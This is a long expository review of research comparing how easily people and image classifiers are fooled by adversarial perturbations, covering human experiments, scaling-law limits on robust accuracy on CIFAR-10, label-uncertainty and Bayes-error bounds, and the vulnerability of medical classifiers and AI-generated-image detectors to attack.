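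The comparison that found people twice as hard to fool is fairer, because both the people and the second network faced a transfer attack, in which the images were altered to fool a first network. It still favours people, because the second network had the same design and training as the first and was likely to share its weaknesses, while a human brain has neither that design nor that training. Some of the twofold difference may therefore reflect how much people differ from the first network. Using a first network that resembled people more closely might narrow the gap or even reverse it.

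Other features of these experiments make people seem easier to fool than they are. Brief viewing prevents them from looking around the picture, and compulsory answers make them guess, sometimes wrongly, when they are unsure. Outside the laboratory, a person can look twice, ask where a picture came from or refuse to answer. The experiments don't measure how much these habits help, so the results need correcting for this bias as well as the one that makes people seem more robust.

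Some researchers think people resist attacks because human vision works differently from a classifier, not merely because attackers can't compute gradients through the brain. In their view, there is generally no small change that would make a person see a rocket in a picture of a cat, so even an attacker who had those gradients would not find one.

Attacks that fool one network often fool others of quite different designs, yet they barely affect people. Zhou and Firestone suggest that this may be because the eye and the computer screen lose very fine perturbations before they reach the brain. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this can't be the main reason, because networks also make mistakes when an attacker changes an object's colour or pose, and people can see those changes.

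### What counts as small

The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues contradicts the claim that no such changes exist, but only if an l2 budget of 30 is small. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, a change of that size moves each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, while the usual ImageNet budget allows four. The largest change within the usual budget has an l2 norm of about 6, so 30 is roughly five times as large.

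The table shows the size of the image changes in the main experiments on one scale. For the attack with an l2 budget, the size is the average change per value if the attacker spreads the budget evenly. For the others, it is the most that any value can change.

| Experiment | Size in steps out of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | 2 | Unlimited | 52% choose the favoured picture, against 50% by guessing |
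| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, targeted attack | About 20 | 200 ms | 60% see the chosen animal, against 11% by guessing |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control |

Elsayed and colleagues altered images more than the attack in the row above theirs did, and gave people less time to look, yet the effect was much weaker. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the network used to design a perturbation matters at least as much as the perturbation's size. A better network might also achieve the 2023 result with a smaller perturbation, though nobody has yet shown this.

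Whether small changes to an image can fool people depends on what "small" means, and it could mean at least three things. If it means that random noise of the same size would not stop people from recognising the picture, then small changes can fool people, at least when they glimpse the picture for up to 800 milliseconds. If it means within the usual limit for ImageNet images, these experiments found that the changes biased people only slightly. If it means that people can't see the change at all, Elsayed and colleagues point out that small changes can't fool people by definition, since a change that makes someone see a different object has changed what that person sees.

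How different the two categories are also matters. All of the targets in the 2023 experiment were animals. Even a dog and a crab both have bodies, legs and eyes that an attack can alter, but turning a cat into a rocket may take a larger change. Veerabadran and colleagues did test more distant pairs, including cats against trucks and elephants against clocks, and people tended to make the predicted choice. But people only had to choose which picture looked slightly more like a clock, for example, which they could do without mistaking either picture for one.

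The claim is therefore wrong if it covers every change that leaves the original picture recognisable under noise. It is still unsettled for changes within the usual size limit and categories as far apart as cats and rockets. The failure of transfer attacks is weak evidence for the claim, because a white-box attack might do much better.

### Noticing that a picture has been altered

Noticing that an image has been altered is different from being fooled by the alteration, so an experiment that measures one provides little evidence about the other. People can notice that someone has altered a photograph of a cat and still see a cat. They can also mistake an altered photograph of a dog for a real crab without noticing the alteration.

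In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been altered. Each person judged 50 pictures, consisting of ten photographs in their original form and in attacked versions at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they noticed most of those at 4/255 and more than 80 per cent of those at 8/255.

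These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life, because participants knew that some pictures had been altered, had seen examples, and could compare several versions of the same bird. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, so the results may not carry over to the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 8/255. Even so, the results count against the common description of standard attacks as invisible, since a person looking for an alteration will often find one at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

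Redgrave and Czajka conclude that the smallest perturbations are the most dangerous in systems with a human operator, because the operator could catch the larger ones. That is reasonable when the attack targets the network, but when it targets the person, noticing the change helps only if the person then answers correctly or declines to answer. Someone who sees odd smudges around what looks like a crab may suspect tampering and still have no way to tell that the original image showed a dog.

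## The argument that human perception is the limit

When an attack turns a photograph of a dog into something everyone sees as a crab, it isn't clear that a person who answers "crab" has made a mistake. A short argument starts from this point and concludes that no classifier can be harder to fool than people are:

1. The correct label for a picture is what people see in it.
2. If a change to a picture makes people answer differently, it has changed what they see.
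3. The new answer is therefore the correct label for the altered picture.
4. So there is no picture on which people are wrong and a classifier is right.

The steps are valid as long as "people" means the same viewers under the same conditions in every step. They don't apply to fact-based labels, such as a biopsy result. For everyday objects, many researchers start from a similar view. *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* describes progress in computer vision as growing agreement between machines and an "implicit human function".

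### Which people, and for how long

What people see depends on how long they look. When Elsayed and colleagues gave people little time to look, some called a spider a snake. They were wrong by the standard of an unhurried viewer, so a classifier that answered "spider" would have been harder to fool than they were. Human perception still sets the standard, so the argument holds, but its conclusion applies only to viewers who take their time.

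It is hard to say how much time is enough, because viewers who have a minute may answer differently from viewers who have a second, and enlarging the picture may change their answers again. Someone who sees the original next to the altered version will know that it was a horse. The more help viewers get, the closer the perception-based label comes to a fact about the original photograph.

Viewers also need to know what the classes cover. According to the instructions for the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, CIFAR-10's "deer" class includes moose. A viewer who didn't know this could see a moose clearly and still choose the wrong label.

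Even informed viewers with unlimited time disagree about some pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to mix pairs of ImageNet classes, such as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other viewers only about 86 per cent of the time. Because people see different things in pictures like these, the argument needs a rule for combining their answers, and the obvious rule is a majority vote.

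### One viewer against a panel

Suppose the correct label is whatever most of a very large crowd would choose after a careful look. Viewers choose between "cat" and "dog", and an altered picture fools each of them 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A panel of five gives the wrong answer if the picture fools at least three members, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

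The panel of five is therefore wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, and a panel of 25 would be wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A classifier that was wrong on 10 per cent of the pictures would be harder to fool than any single viewer but easier to fool than the panel of five.

In practice nobody can ask the whole crowd, so the panel's majority answer becomes the answer key. A classifier that always gave the crowd's answer would match this key 94.2 per cent of the time, while a sixth viewer would match it 76.5 per cent of the time. The classifier's remaining 5.8 per cent of mismatches would be the panel's mistakes. No classifier could outscore the panel, because the panel matches its own key every time.

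The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that no classifier can be harder to fool than the group whose answers define the label. A classifier can still be harder to fool than any individual member of that group.

### When one picture fools everyone

The panel does so well because its members make mistakes independently. An attack can prevent that, since everybody sees the same altered picture. In the extreme case, one altered picture in five fools every viewer and the other four fool nobody. Each viewer is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but so is a panel of any size. A panel also helps little in a milder case, where a fifth of the pictures each fool 80 per cent of viewers and the rest each fool 5 per cent. The average viewer is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a panel of five is wrong 18.9 per cent of the time.

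People make the same mistakes on pictures designed to change their answers. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 handwritten digits, with a limit on how many pixels could change. For 55 of the digits, at least 70 per cent of viewers agreed on a new label. If viewers had made mistakes independently, their wrong answers would have been spread across the nine other digits.

So far, the original label has counted as correct. If human consensus determines the correct label instead, an answer that nearly everyone gives is right by definition, so a classifier can beat individual people only on mistakes that most others don't make. How much this matters in practice depends on how often an attack within the usual limit on image changes makes most people see something else.

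### A plateau near 90 per cent

The main evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who asked why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only about 71 per cent, and whether larger networks and more data would be enough to fix it. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on between 5 and 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 is far too small for this, so they used image generators to make more pictures in the same style. They measured the quality of the generated pictures with FID, a score that compares their statistics with those of real pictures and is zero when the two match exactly.

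They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. For a network with N weights trained on D pictures of perfect quality, one version is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

with fitted values A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The loss L combines performance on clean test pictures and on the same pictures after 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The term with N shrinks as the network grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grows, but both shrink slowly. Halving the N term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the D term takes about 20 times as many pictures. E stays the same however large the network and the data set become. Poorer pictures raise it, by a factor of (1 + FID) to the power 0.16.

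To turn losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line to the results of its own networks:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The formulas predict accuracy well near the data. The team's best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures. Given those numbers and the quality of the best generator, the formulas predict an accuracy of about 74 per cent, and the network scored 73.71 per cent against AutoAttack. If N and D grow without limit and the pictures are perfect, only E is left, and the predicted accuracy is 89.8 per cent.

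Making a classifier as hard to fool as people is not feasible through scale alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best network needed.

The plateau is much less certain than the trend towards it, because the best network is still 16 points below the plateau. No generator makes perfect pictures, and with one of the best real ones (FID 1.76) the predicted plateau is about 84 per cent. The team also fitted a different formula, in which poor pictures limit the benefit of adding more of them. Its value of E is 0.52, which gives a plateau of 86.8 per cent even for perfect pictures. The straight line relating loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere, since it predicts 126 per cent accuracy at zero loss.

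Other scaling studies don't establish where the plateau is. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data brought a smaller gain, but gains can shrink while robustness still approaches 100 per cent. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision networks and finds that robustness follows the logarithm of data and network size, which has no plateau. Its attacks were random noise, masks and other changes that don't use a network's gradients, so robustness to worst-case attacks could well follow a different curve.

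### The pictures that fooled the best network

Bartoldson and colleagues also considered whether the plateau came from a flaw in their formulas or in the test. They ran AutoAttack on their best network and kept the 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures that it got wrong. Three people gave each altered picture one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, marked their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean version. They worked at home or in their offices, in batches of 100 over several days. The team also gave the altered pictures to GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model.

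The team counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four judges (GPT-4 included) chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39 per cent of them, the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. These pictures showed deer, dogs and birds, although the originals had no sign of such animals. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

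On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64 per cent of the 2,629 pictures. To get a score for the whole test set, the team assumed that people would also be right about all 7,371 altered pictures that the network had got right. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46 per cent, and the same calculation gives 85.31 per cent for GPT-4.

The study shows that the argument matters at the usual budget of 8/255, not only for the much larger changes used in most experiments on people. But the figure of 90.46 per cent is too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

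The three people were members of the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well, knew that an attacker had altered the pictures, and presumably knew what the study was looking for. This could have made them better at classifying the altered pictures correctly or more inclined to find that the attack had worked. The web page also showed them their scores as they went, so they could have learned patterns in how the attack altered pictures.

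The assumption about the other 7,371 pictures favours people. If they mislabelled 2 per cent of these, their overall accuracy would be 89.0 per cent, and if they mislabelled 5 per cent, 86.8 per cent. The team therefore describes its estimate as an upper bound.

The attack doesn't cause all the mistakes, because many of the pictures that fool a strong network are hard to classify even before they are altered. People's accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the altered pictures than on the clean versions, so they must have got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. Without any attack, people would therefore still lose roughly three of the 9.5 points that separate them from a perfect score.

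Finally, people faced only a transfer attack, in which the images were altered to fool a network rather than them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not show how people would do under a direct attack, so people's 90.46 per cent is not comparable to the network's 73.71 per cent.

A test with more people, recruited from outside the team, would remove some of these doubts. The public quiz was meant to help, but it has only 25 pictures, and before labeling any of them, visitors read that nearly invisible changes trick people.

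### Whether the two figures match for a reason

The scaling law levels off at about 90 per cent, which is also about what people score, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat this agreement as support for both results. They explain that roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fit their original labels, so people and networks of any size can match those labels only by luck.

Such pictures clearly exist, and they should keep scores below 100 per cent unless something in the altered picture still reveals the original class. But the close match between the plateau and the human figure is probably partly luck, because both estimates are loose enough that they could easily have differed by five points. Reasonable choices put the plateau anywhere from 84 to 90 per cent. The human figure could be 87 per cent if people make mistakes on the pictures they weren't shown, or nearly 93 per cent,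 because by the team's own rule 9,273 of the 10,000 altered pictures are still valid.

They also describe different attacks. The scaling law predicts accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. More importantly, it describes an attack on an imaginary network of unlimited size, whereas people saw pictures designed to fool a network with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. A better network would force the attacker to find different perturbations, which might change what people see more or less often. In the animal experiment of Gaziv and colleagues, an attack's success on people depended heavily on the network used to design it.

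The scaling law predicts how many pictures a huge network would get wrong, but not which ones. The explanation would be much more convincing if larger networks kept improving on the valid pictures but not on the 727 invalid ones.

Later work gives the explanation some informal support. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a classifier that combines views of each picture at several resolutions, and found that the perturbations that fooled it at 8/255 often affected people in the same way. At a lecture, he showed one attacked picture of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience answered "road" and "mountain", as the classifier had. The demonstration used only two pictures, which Fort, one of the classifier's designers, chose himself, and he gives no count of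 the answers.

The results of Reznik and colleagues suggest the opposite. They made 1,008 pictures by adjusting an image generator's inputs until two of four robust ImageNet networks favoured different labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

The design of the experiment guarantees that the networks agree with people about 50 per cent of the time on average, because the two networks shown each picture give opposite answers, so whenever one agrees with a person, the other disagrees. The main finding is that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They matched a person's choice 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the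 time.

Robust networks and people therefore place the boundaries between classes differently, and the two 90 per cent figures are not good evidence that they recognise pictures in the same way. They could still share a limit, because an attack that destroys whatever made a picture look like a horse may cause both to fail, even if they recognise horses differently. Reznik and colleagues also used generated mixtures of ImageNet classes, so their results may have little bearing on small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs.

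### Limits from uncertain labels

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates a limit from the data alone, without showing people altered pictures. An attacker can cause a mistake by changing a picture into an input that the classifier already gets wrong, if that input is within the perturbation budget. A classifier with a given clean error rate is therefore hardest to fool when its errors lie in a region with as few other pictures nearby as possible. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a clean error rate of 8 per cent, the paper reports that this reasoning limits robust accuracy to about 90 per cent.

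This allows the errors to fall anywhere, including on perfectly clear pictures, but real classifiers make more of their mistakes on doubtful ones. Zhang and Evans therefore used the human judgements in CIFAR-10H to give each picture x, with official label c(x), an uncertainty score:

$$1 - p\big(c(x)\mid x\big) + \max_{k \neq c(x)} p(k \mid x)$$

Here p is the share of people who chose a label. The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was as popular as the official one, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. A picture labelled "cat" that 80 per cent of people called a cat and 20 per cent a dog scores 0.4. The average over the test set is below 0.1, but the pictures that leading robust networks got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23. When Zhang and Evans required a classifier's errors to average at least 0.17, the limit fell to about 82 per cent, compared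 with the 66 per cent scored by the best network at the time.

The 82 per cent limit applies only to classifiers that misclassify at least 8 per cent of clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassifies 6.3 per cent, so the limit does not apply to it. The method would give no limit for a classifier that made no errors on clean images. Zhang and Evans's search may also have missed more compact regions, in which case the true limit is higher.

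The scores also describe clean pictures, so they miss cases like the horse that people see as a dog, which was clearly a horse before the attack. Clean pictures with very uncertain labels are too rare to explain most failures. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network skip the 2 per cent of pictures with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent. It could have risen to 60.7 per cent at most, so the network had failed on nearly all the skipped pictures, but it still failed on almost 40 per cent of the rest.

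### Limits from overlapping classes

Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when the same picture could belong to more than one class. If a blurred shape is a cat 70 per cent of the time and a dog otherwise, even the best answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness adds to this error. A robust classifier has to give the same answer for every allowed change to a picture, and the altered versions of a cat picture may overlap with those of a dog picture. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes this as a source of error in addition to ordinary ambiguity.

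Suppose, for example, that pictures are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, with cats below 5 and dogs above. No picture is ambiguous, so the Bayes error is zero. Now let an attacker move each picture by up to 0.5 without changing its correct label. A classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5 can be fooled on every picture between 4.5 and 5.5, a tenth of the total. Moving the switching point protects some pictures of one animal but exposes at least as many of the other, so no classifier can have more than 90 per cent robust accuracy.

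Zhang and Sun estimated the overlap between the CIFAR-10 classes at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. They concluded that certified robust accuracy, the share of test pictures on which a proof rules out any successful attack, can't exceed 67.49 per cent. The best certified result rose from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023, still below that limit.

But the derivation doesn't depend on having a proof, so the limit should hold for every classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues measured 73.71 per cent at 8/255, which is hard to reconcile with the limit because a network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. Either AutoAttack missed many successful perturbations or the limit is too low.

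The second explanation seems more likely. To measure the overlap, Zhang and Sun had to use a few thousand pictures to estimate how each class is spread through a space of 3,072 dimensions. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a smooth bump around each picture and adds up the bumps. If the bumps are too wide, two classes will seem to overlap even when their pictures are far apart.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that the classes in real data sets may be well separated. They reply that photography and compression always lose information, and that more than a third of the pictures in CIFAR-10H have no single agreed label. Some labels are certainly in doubt, but a few people clicking "dog" for a picture of a cat doesn't show that any real picture of a dog lies within 2/255 of it.

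| Estimate for CIFAR-10 | Budget | Limit on accuracy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, scaling law | 8/255 | About 90%, or 87% with another formula | The trend continues to unlimited size and perfect data |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, three people | 8/255 | 90.46% | People are right about 7,371 pictures they never saw |
| Zhang and Evans | 8/255 | About 82% | At least 8% clean errors, mostly on doubtful pictures |
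| Zhang and Sun | 2/255 | 67.49% | The estimated overlap between classes is accurate |

Neither Zhang and Evans nor Zhang and Sun measured how people respond to altered pictures. If the limits they describe are right, those limits apply equally to human viewers and networks, so they don't establish which can get closer to them.

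## The argument that a classifier can be harder to fool than people

A limit that applies equally to people and networks leaves open which of them comes closer to it. With a perception-based label, people as a group win by definition. But if the label is fact-based, everyone who looks at the image can be wrong about it, so a machine could do better. The argument that a machine could also do better under attack has four premises:

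1. Some labels are fact-based.
2. Images carry information about those facts that people do not use.
3. A classifier can learn to use this information.
4. What the classifier learns holds up when an attacker alters the image.

The classifier only has to give the right answer more often than people do when an attacker with the same perturbation budget tries to fool each of them. If the first three premises are true, it would be more accurate than people on unaltered images, and for some tasks the evidence for these premises is good. Only the fourth premise is about attacks, and it is by far the weakest.

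### An illusion that a program can measure

In 1995 Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, drew a checkerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. One of the light squares in the shadow has the same grey value as one of the dark squares outside it, so a program that reads the pixel values finds no difference between them. But nearly everyone sees the square in the shadow as much lighter, even after learning that the two greys are the same.

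With a small change, the picture satisfies all four premises. Suppose an artist redraws it so that the square in the shadow has an average pixel value of 110 out of 255 and the other square has an average of 130. The illusion is strong, so even without an attack, the first square would probably still look lighter to people, although it is now darker. A program compares the average pixel values of the two squares. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the first average to at most 118 and lower the second to no less than 122, so the program gives the right answer whatever the attacker does.

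A machine can therefore be harder to fool than people, at least on a question like this one. But the program didn't have to learn anything, because its designer could write down the rule, and nobody can write down a rule for recognising a tumour or a horse.

Whether people make a mistake here is also debatable. Adelson himself thought that the visual system is a poor light meter, but that measuring light isn't its purpose. People usually want to know which square has the lighter paint, and in the pictured scene that is the square in the shadow. The first premise therefore needs some care, because a fact-based label shows that people are wrong only if they were trying to answer the question that the label settles.

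### What a photograph of the eye reveals

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on retinal photographs from about 284,000 patients, using facts from the patients' records as labels. When they tested it on pairs of photographs from other patients, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it scored the man's higher for "male" about 97 per cent of the time. It also estimated age with an average error of about 3.3 years.

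Eye doctors knew of no sign that distinguishes men's retinas from women's, so they would presumably have done little better than guess. The example is unusually clear evidence for the first three premises, because the patient's sex is a fact, the photograph evidently contains information about it, and a network learned to use that information although doctors hadn't.

The usual objection to medical results of this kind is that the network may have learned something about the clinic instead of the patient. If one hospital treats sicker people and uses a different camera, the camera's colours predict disease, so a network can score well on photographs from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere. This is less of a worry for predicting sex than for most diagnoses, because the same clinics photograph men and women with the same cameras.

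### Telling generated images from photographs

Whether a portrait came from a camera or an image generator is a fact about its history, and people can get it wrong. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,667 adults with 19 general-purpose models. The researchers started with 70 photographs of faces and had two image generators each make a version of every photograph. Each adult practised on four pictures and then judged 20 more, half of them real. Each model was given the same four pictures with the correct answers and judged 198 pictures, one at a time.

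The adults were right 85 per cent of the time. Averages ranged from 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties to 65.9 per cent for those in their sixties. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored 87.1 per cent, about level with young adults. A month later, the researchers tested five newer models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 per cent.

Another of the newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7 per cent of the real photographs as generated, so its overall score was 88.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculated d′, a measure of how well someone separates two kinds of picture regardless of which answer they favour. It was 3.4 for Claude Fable 5, 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2.4 for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 evidently got more information from the portraits than young adults did, but it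 answered "generated" too often.

This supports the second and third premises, but the result depends on the pictures used. The generated portraits dated from July 2025, a year before the models that beat people. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and damaged parcels, and had six generators imitate each one. The 136 participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

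The four models in that study never labelled a real photograph as generated, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the two strongest generators. On an equal mix of real photographs and those images, they would have scored about 53 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent from always answering "real". They were older than the models that beat young adults on portraits, so newer models might do better. The best generators may also leave much less evidence to detect. If a generator's images had exactly the same statistics as photographs, the second premise would be false for this task.

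The human score varies just as much. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão chose 120 difficult pictures, and his 165 participants scored 54 per cent. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76 per cent of generated images and 74 per cent of photographs, but their accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. A claim that machines beat people at this task therefore means little unless it specifies the images and the people tested.

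People may also ignore useful information only because they lack practice. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people with no time limit, before and after showing them a few more examples. People identified 42 per cent of the generated images before and 56 per cent after, and their accuracy on real photographs rose by about four points. If a classifier's advantage depends on people being beginners, an hour's training might reduce it.

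Attacks raise a further problem for the first premise. If an attacker has changed every pixel of a photograph by computer, it isn't obvious that the result is still a photograph. Li, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling every image according to its original source, whatever has happened to it since. This rule is sensible, but it is a convention, like the rule that an edited photograph of a horse is still a photograph of a horse.

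### Photographs distorted almost beyond recognition

A photograph of a dog may be so distorted that viewers can't tell what it shows. The correct answer is still known from the original photograph, so in this kind of test the label works much like a fact-based one, even if it came from a person's judgement of the clean picture.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people and networks on 17 sets of distorted images, and the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy. Results like this are open to doubt because networks trained on huge collections of web images have already seen plenty of blur, noise and heavy compression. They may have become familiar with common distortions without getting better at handling unfamiliar ones.

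*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches from unrelated pictures. The other four break it into bent vertical lines, shift and recolour parts of it like a faulty video signal, scatter geometric shapes over it, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, and the strongest is meant to defeat either people or a standard network.

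Nineteen students sat in a darkened booth and looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 classes, such as "dog", "boat" or "chair". Guessing would give a score of about 6 per cent, and students earned a bonus for high scores. The researchers also tested 58 models, and a network called EVA-G had the best average score.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
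|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Faulty signal | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Checkerboard lighting | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Patches | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

EVA-G leads the average person by about 20 points, but nearly all of that lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best person scores higher. A test with more mosaics and fewer geometric shapes could have favoured people. The "best person" score also combines results from several people, because each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, averaged 54.1 per cent, close to that combined score.

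The distorted pictures contain more information than people or EVA-G used. Training another network on photographs with the same six distortions raised its average accuracy from about 57 to 88 per cent. Some of this information is probably in the background. At the greatest strength, the patches cover about 92 per cent of the object, but a strip of water may still suggest a boat. People and networks also tended to fail on different pictures. The networks' agreement with people was between about 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means that their mistakes coincide as often as chance predicts and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

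So by 2024 the best networks matched or beat people on these distorted photographs, at least when people had only a few seconds. This is good evidence for the second and third premises but little evidence about the fourth, because the researchers chose the distortions in advance and applied them to every picture, without searching for the version of each picture that would fool a particular network.

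### Patterns that are useful but easy to change

The most serious challenge to the fourth premise is that the information people miss may be exactly what an attacker can change most easily. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this case with a simple definition. A feature f is any number that a program can compute from a picture x. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

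$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true on average after an attacker has changed each picture to do the most damage within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

If photographs of cats contained a faint pattern of stripes two steps brighter than the background, and photographs of dogs contained the same stripes two steps darker, nobody would notice, but a network could use the stripes to classify every picture correctly. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could reverse the stripes in any picture and make a network that relied on them wrong every time. People would still be right, because the features they use, such as the animal's ears, would hardly change.

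To test whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They perturbed each picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as the new class, then changed its label to match. To a person, nearly all the new labels would look wrong. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "cat".

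They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. It classified 63.3 per cent correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class. In a stricter version, each class had one fixed replacement label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". Learning from the visible content would then lead to wrong answers, yet the network still scored 43.7 per cent.

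Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and the loss function doesn't favour patterns that people can see or that are hard to change. A network can therefore be more accurate than people and also easier to fool. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the only cause of adversarial examples. Other researchers have constructed some that fool a network without using such predictive patterns.

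Their result doesn't refute the fourth premise, though, because a pattern that people miss isn't necessarily easy to change. People misjudge the grey squares in Adelson's picture, but an attacker can shift the average value of a square by only eight steps. The argument needs patterns like this average that predict the label, survive the attack and play no part in human judgement. Adversarial training should favour them, since it penalises a network for relying on anything the attacker can reverse. It is unclear how much of the machine's advantage would be left if it relied only on such patterns.

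### Detectors under attack

The evidence so far suggests that classifiers would lose much of their accuracy under attack. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues attacked ordinary networks that classified retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. White-box PGD cut the accuracy of all three from roughly 90 per cent to about zero.

Detectors of generated images have the same weakness. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that compress an image, rebuild it and measure the difference from the original. A small difference suggests that a generator made the image. The attack adds an imperceptible perturbation to a generated image to make the difference larger, so the detector calls the image real. An attack designed against one of these detectors also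 works on others, because they all depend on the same measurement. *RAID* (2025) tested seven other recent detectors with transfer attacks and judged them too unreliable for wide use unless they become more resistant to attack.

Changes too small to see should barely affect people's answers. On images attacked this way, a person who is right only 65 per cent of the time could therefore beat a detector that is nearly perfect on clean images. None of these studies tested people and detectors on the same attacked images, so the size of the difference is unknown.

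Some detectors fail even without an attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues sent images through messaging and social media apps several times. A detector called SAFE caught 98.3 per cent of the generated images before this and only 0.9 per cent afterwards. The signs it relied on were apparently too faint to survive compression.

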